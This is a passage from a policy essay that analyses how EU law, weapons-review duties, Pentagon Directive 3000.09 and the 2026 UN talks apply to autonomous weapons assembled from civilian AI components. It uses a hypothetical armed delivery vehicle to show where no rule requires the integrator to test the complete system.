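Export controls also offer little protection when the integrator is a friendly government. A licensing officer asks who will receive a component and what they will use it for. If an allied army wants to put it in a weapon, the officer may approve the sale even if no one has tested the component with the weapon's other parts.

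## Legal duties on whoever builds and uses the combined system

Governments can also regulate the finished system, regardless of who supplied its parts. EU law places most of its duties on companies, while the law of war and the Pentagon's rules bind the armed forces that acquire and use weapons.

One example can illustrate how all of these rules apply. A German developer sells a driving program for delivery vans. A French integrator joins it to a target-recognition program and a gun, producing a vehicle that can find and attack targets without a person choosing them. The army of a country outside the EU buys the vehicle and uses it in a war.

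### The EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or recognise people from a distance. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it.

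Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk becomes its legal provider. If a security company trained the German developer's pedestrian detector to recognise individual people in the street, it would take on all the provider's duties, even if it had written very little of the software. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or sells one under its own name.

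The developer would still have to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the developer had clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of sale can therefore end the duty to help, and a customer who makes the system high-risk anyway still has to document the developer's software.

Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider what information, access and other help they will give. People who publish components under an open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had a separate duty to give documentation to companies that build on them, but all except the most powerful open-source models are exempt from that duty too. An integrator that downloads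 an open-source component can therefore bear all the legal responsibility without having a right to information about the component from its developer.

The high-risk duties, including those in Article 25, were due to apply from August 2026. The EU's 2026 amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

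These duties would have little effect in the example, even after those dates. The EU's vehicle-approval rules cover vans, and the Act's requirements can apply to vans only through future changes to those rules. The Act does not cover the armed vehicle at all, because it excludes systems that companies sell or armed forces use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The developer's duty to help the integrator therefore does not apply either.

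The Act's preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that international law is better suited to regulating lethal force. This justification is weaker because international law has no specific rules on autonomous weapons.

If the integrator also sold the vehicle to police forces, the vehicle's purpose would no longer be exclusively military and the Act could apply again. Even then, the Act's high-risk police uses are ones such as assessing evidence or predicting who will offend, and an armed vehicle that does not identify individuals doesn't clearly match any of them. This is a weakness of classifying AI systems by purpose. CFG contrasts the Act with the Biden administration's order on AI, since revoked, which called general-purpose models "dual-use" because of what they might be able to do.

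### Product liability

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The previous directive, from 1985, left it unclear whether software counted as a product. The new one expressly includes software, whether sold inside a machine, as a download or as an online service.

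The manufacturer of the finished product is liable for its defects. The maker of a component is also liable if the manufacturer chose to include that component and its defect made the whole product defective. Suppose a van running the German program hits a cyclist, the damages are €1 million, and the van maker is 80% responsible. The cyclist can claim the full €1 million from the program's developer, which then has to recover €800,000 from the van maker. This protects the cyclist if one of the companies goes bankrupt, and it gives each company a reason to find out how reliable the other is.

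Courts must also consider how a product is affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it. This provision could cover problems like the radar interference between Uber's and Volvo's systems.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes liable as its manufacturer, and the maker of a component is not liable for a defect caused by the design of the product that contains it. For example, if a driving program works well in a van but tips over a vehicle with a heavy gun on its roof, the company that combined the two would normally have to pay.

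Volunteers who give away open-source software are exempt from liability, but a company that builds their software into its product is liable for the result. This division seems sensible because an injured person can still sue the company.

The directive has no general exclusion for military equipment, so a bystander run over by the armed vehicle during a test in France might have a claim. It offers much less to people harmed in the war. A weapon that hits what its operator intended is not defective in the ordinary sense. A victim may have no way to learn whether the software or a commander picked the target. A European court might also have to apply the law of the country where the attack took place instead of the directive.

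### Legal reviews of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined the Protocol. The United States, India, Israel and Turkey have not, although the United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

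The duty to review weapons belongs to states, not companies. Nobody has to review the driving program while it steers vans, because it is not a weapon. A state that buys the armed vehicle has to review it if that state has joined the Protocol. It is less clear whether France must review the vehicle when a private French company builds it only for export, because the French state may not be developing or acquiring it.

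The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) reminded diplomats in March that these reviews are a legal obligation, but some states ignore it. Ukraine's delegate told UN talks in September that some members of the Protocol had no review procedure while some non-members had effective ones, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). States don't have to publish their reviews, so outsiders usually cannot tell how thorough they were.

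Article 36 mentions only new weapons, which leaves open whether it covers updates. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a December draft from the same UN expert group, recommended reviewing any change with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. In the September debate on the wording, Britain preferred "material", a term weapons lawyers already use. Ukraine wanted to keep the recommendation on modifications separate from the one on new weapons, as a safeguard against misuse. The chair adopted "material" throughout the text because he found words like "substantially" too ambiguous.

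"Material" is still hard to apply to a combined system. An update to the driving program can raise the share of false alarms from target recognition, even though it leaves target recognition unchanged and so may look harmless. For example, a detector might flag 95% of military vehicles and 1% of civilian ones. On a quiet road with 20 military and 80 civilian vehicles, it flags 19 military vehicles and about one civilian vehicle. If the new driving program chooses a faster road with 20 military and 2,000 civilian vehicles, the same detector flags 19 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so more than half its alarms are wrong.

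The phrase "anticipated effects" is broad enough to cover this update, but only a reviewer who understood the whole vehicle would know to look for the problem, and that requires information from the suppliers. The December draft encouraged states to share their review practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Turkey said in September that the group's report should not require anyone to share source code or training data, according to another United Nations transcript.

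### The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09

The US armed forces must also follow Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The January 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders could exercise that judgment by deciding where and when to use a weapon and what it may attack, so a person does not have to approve every shot.

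Senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon both before formal development and before the armed forces first use it. The policy chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions, with the research chief joining for the first and the acquisition chief for the second. They consider whether the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, whether it can stop or refer the decision to a person when it leaves its limits, and whether its operators can understand it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these approvals when there is an urgent military need.

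A weapon's ability to select targets triggers the approvals. If a weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, the directive calls it semi-autonomous and generally exempts it. If the US Army bought the French vehicle with automatic target selection disabled, it would not need the two approvals until it wanted to enable that function, even though the driving program, the gun and most of the other software would be the same. Ukraine's last-mile modules would also count as semi-autonomous, because the pilot picks the target before the software takes over.

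Some supervised defensive weapons are also exempt if they protect bases or crewed vehicles from attacks that are too fast or too numerous. The self-driving air defences that Applied Intuition and SNC have proposed might qualify, depending on what they protect and how closely a person supervises them.

The directive is clearer about updates than Article 36 is. Engineers must retest the weapon after changes to its hardware or software. A large enough change in the algorithms, mission, surroundings or types of target can also require new approval from the senior officials. Moving the French vehicle from open country to a city could therefore require new approval, even if its software stayed the same.

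But the directive binds only the Pentagon, so the French integrator and its foreign customer can ignore it. Because it is a policy, the Pentagon can also rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although Congress has required notice of any change within 30 days. An AI company that accepts "any lawful use" of its model cannot count on these tests staying as they are.

### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than ten years. Their expert group adopted a report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. According to the chair's summary in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the report includes a definition, a requirement for human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and provisions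 on responsibility.

The definition suits combined systems unusually well. The December draft described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that finds, chooses and attacks targets without an operator intervening. The French vehicle can meet this description even if its driving program is not a weapon. Just before the report was adopted, the chair recorded that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected wording based on its design purpose or main function. The integrator therefore could not avoid the definition by selling the vehicle as a patrol robot.

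The chair distinguished between a particular group of targets that soldiers have identified, such as one formation, and a category of targets from which the system chooses. Only the second case clearly falls within the definition, so a system ordered to attack any truck on a certain road would be covered. Scout AI's order to destroy a blue truck is harder to classify, because the commander had one truck in mind but the software determined which object it was.

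The talks were less successful in dealing with transfers of such weapons. The December draft would have had states refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. The chair removed this paragraph in September. Some delegations thought "shall" sounded too much like a treaty, and he feared "should" would weaken existing law. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia regretted that the text did not address transfers and the diversion of weapons to other users, according to another United Nations transcript. The deleted paragraph would have covered the sale from France to the foreign army in the example.

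The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had other objections to the draft report. It wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they would struggle to spare wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. For other objects, ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time, then returns to civilian use before the strike. The paper also warns that states and armed groups may acquire, modify or misuse weapons designed to attack people.

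Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged that the final report understated the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that another round of talks without a negotiating mandate would not settle the remaining disagreements.

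The review conference ended on 21 November without that mandate. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that major military powers, including the United States and Russia, opposed it, which was enough to block it because decisions require the consensus of the convention's 128 member states. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing law was enough, and had said in September that each state should decide for itself how to keep weapons under human control. The campaigners counted 98 states that supported binding rules or were open to them.

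The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide whether it will be binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate. Both views have some merit, because the group will now draft an instrument instead of a list of elements, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate can also block a binding result. Turkey, which joined the September consensus, has said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument.

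### Where no rule reaches

The existing law of war, including the ban on attacking civilians, applies to the French vehicle just as it does to a rifle. The gaps are mostly in the checks that should happen before anyone uses the vehicle.

| Event | Who has a duty | What can go unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells the driving program for vans | The developer and the van maker, for vehicle safety and defects | What else a customer might join it to |
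| The integrator adds target recognition and a gun | The integrator, mainly under export law | Whether the complete vehicle can tell civilians from soldiers |
| The foreign army buys the vehicle | Its government, which must review the weapon if it has joined the Protocol | Whether the review was competent, or took place at all |
| The developer issues an update | The foreign government, if it considers the change material | Effects on targeting that nobody connects with the driving program |
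| An armed group captures the vehicle and copies its software | The group, under the law of war | Everything before the first attack |

The second row is the most important. The integrator is the first organisation to hold the whole system, yet none of the five sets of rules clearly requires it to have the armed vehicle independently tested before delivery. The customer can demand such tests in the contract, but a customer at war may prefer to have the vehicle sooner.

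Diplomatic forums leave a similar gap. Boulanin and colleagues found that negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, largely left out how civilian AI could be turned into weapons, because military uses were outside their scope. Talks on autonomous weapons and a series of summits on responsible military AI have focused on the military domain. In about 2024, CFG found that no widely accepted international agreement on dual-use technology explicitly listed advanced AI.

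The September definition narrows this gap a little because it covers a weapon regardless of what its parts were originally made for. It does not address the German developer's earlier decisions about what to publish, whom to sell to and what to tell the buyer about the program's limits. Diplomats could discuss those decisions under either heading, but so far neither kind of forum has taken responsibility for them.

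### Final use or components

Rules on final use have a large advantage over rules on components. A ban on using the armed vehicle against people would apply no matter who supplied its parts, and it would not require restricting the driving software in delivery vans. It would still apply if a supplier published its program or a new supplier appeared.

Such rules depend heavily on the states they are meant to restrain. They often matter only after an attack, when somebody has to prove what the weapon did. Investigators still disagree about whether Russia's V2U drones choose their own targets, even with captured drones to examine, so a law against autonomous attacks would have been hard to enforce in that case. Armed groups may ignore the rules, but a ban that kept states from mass-producing the weapons would also leave fewer for those groups to obtain.

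Controls on components can take effect earlier than rules on use, but they are usually a poor substitute because they work mainly when a component is scarce.

A duty on the integrator would be the better complement. A government that already requires a licence to export the armed vehicle could make independent tests of the complete system a condition of that licence, and require a new test after any update that affects where the vehicle goes or what it attacks. Governments could also require component suppliers to disclose known limits to military integrators as well as civilian ones, and neither duty would require a worldwide treaty.

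The main objection is that a buyer who finds French testing too slow can go to a country that does not require it, and the French government may care more about losing the sale than about the missing test. Exporting countries could reduce this problem by agreeing on a common test, but it would be only as strict as the least willing country allowed.
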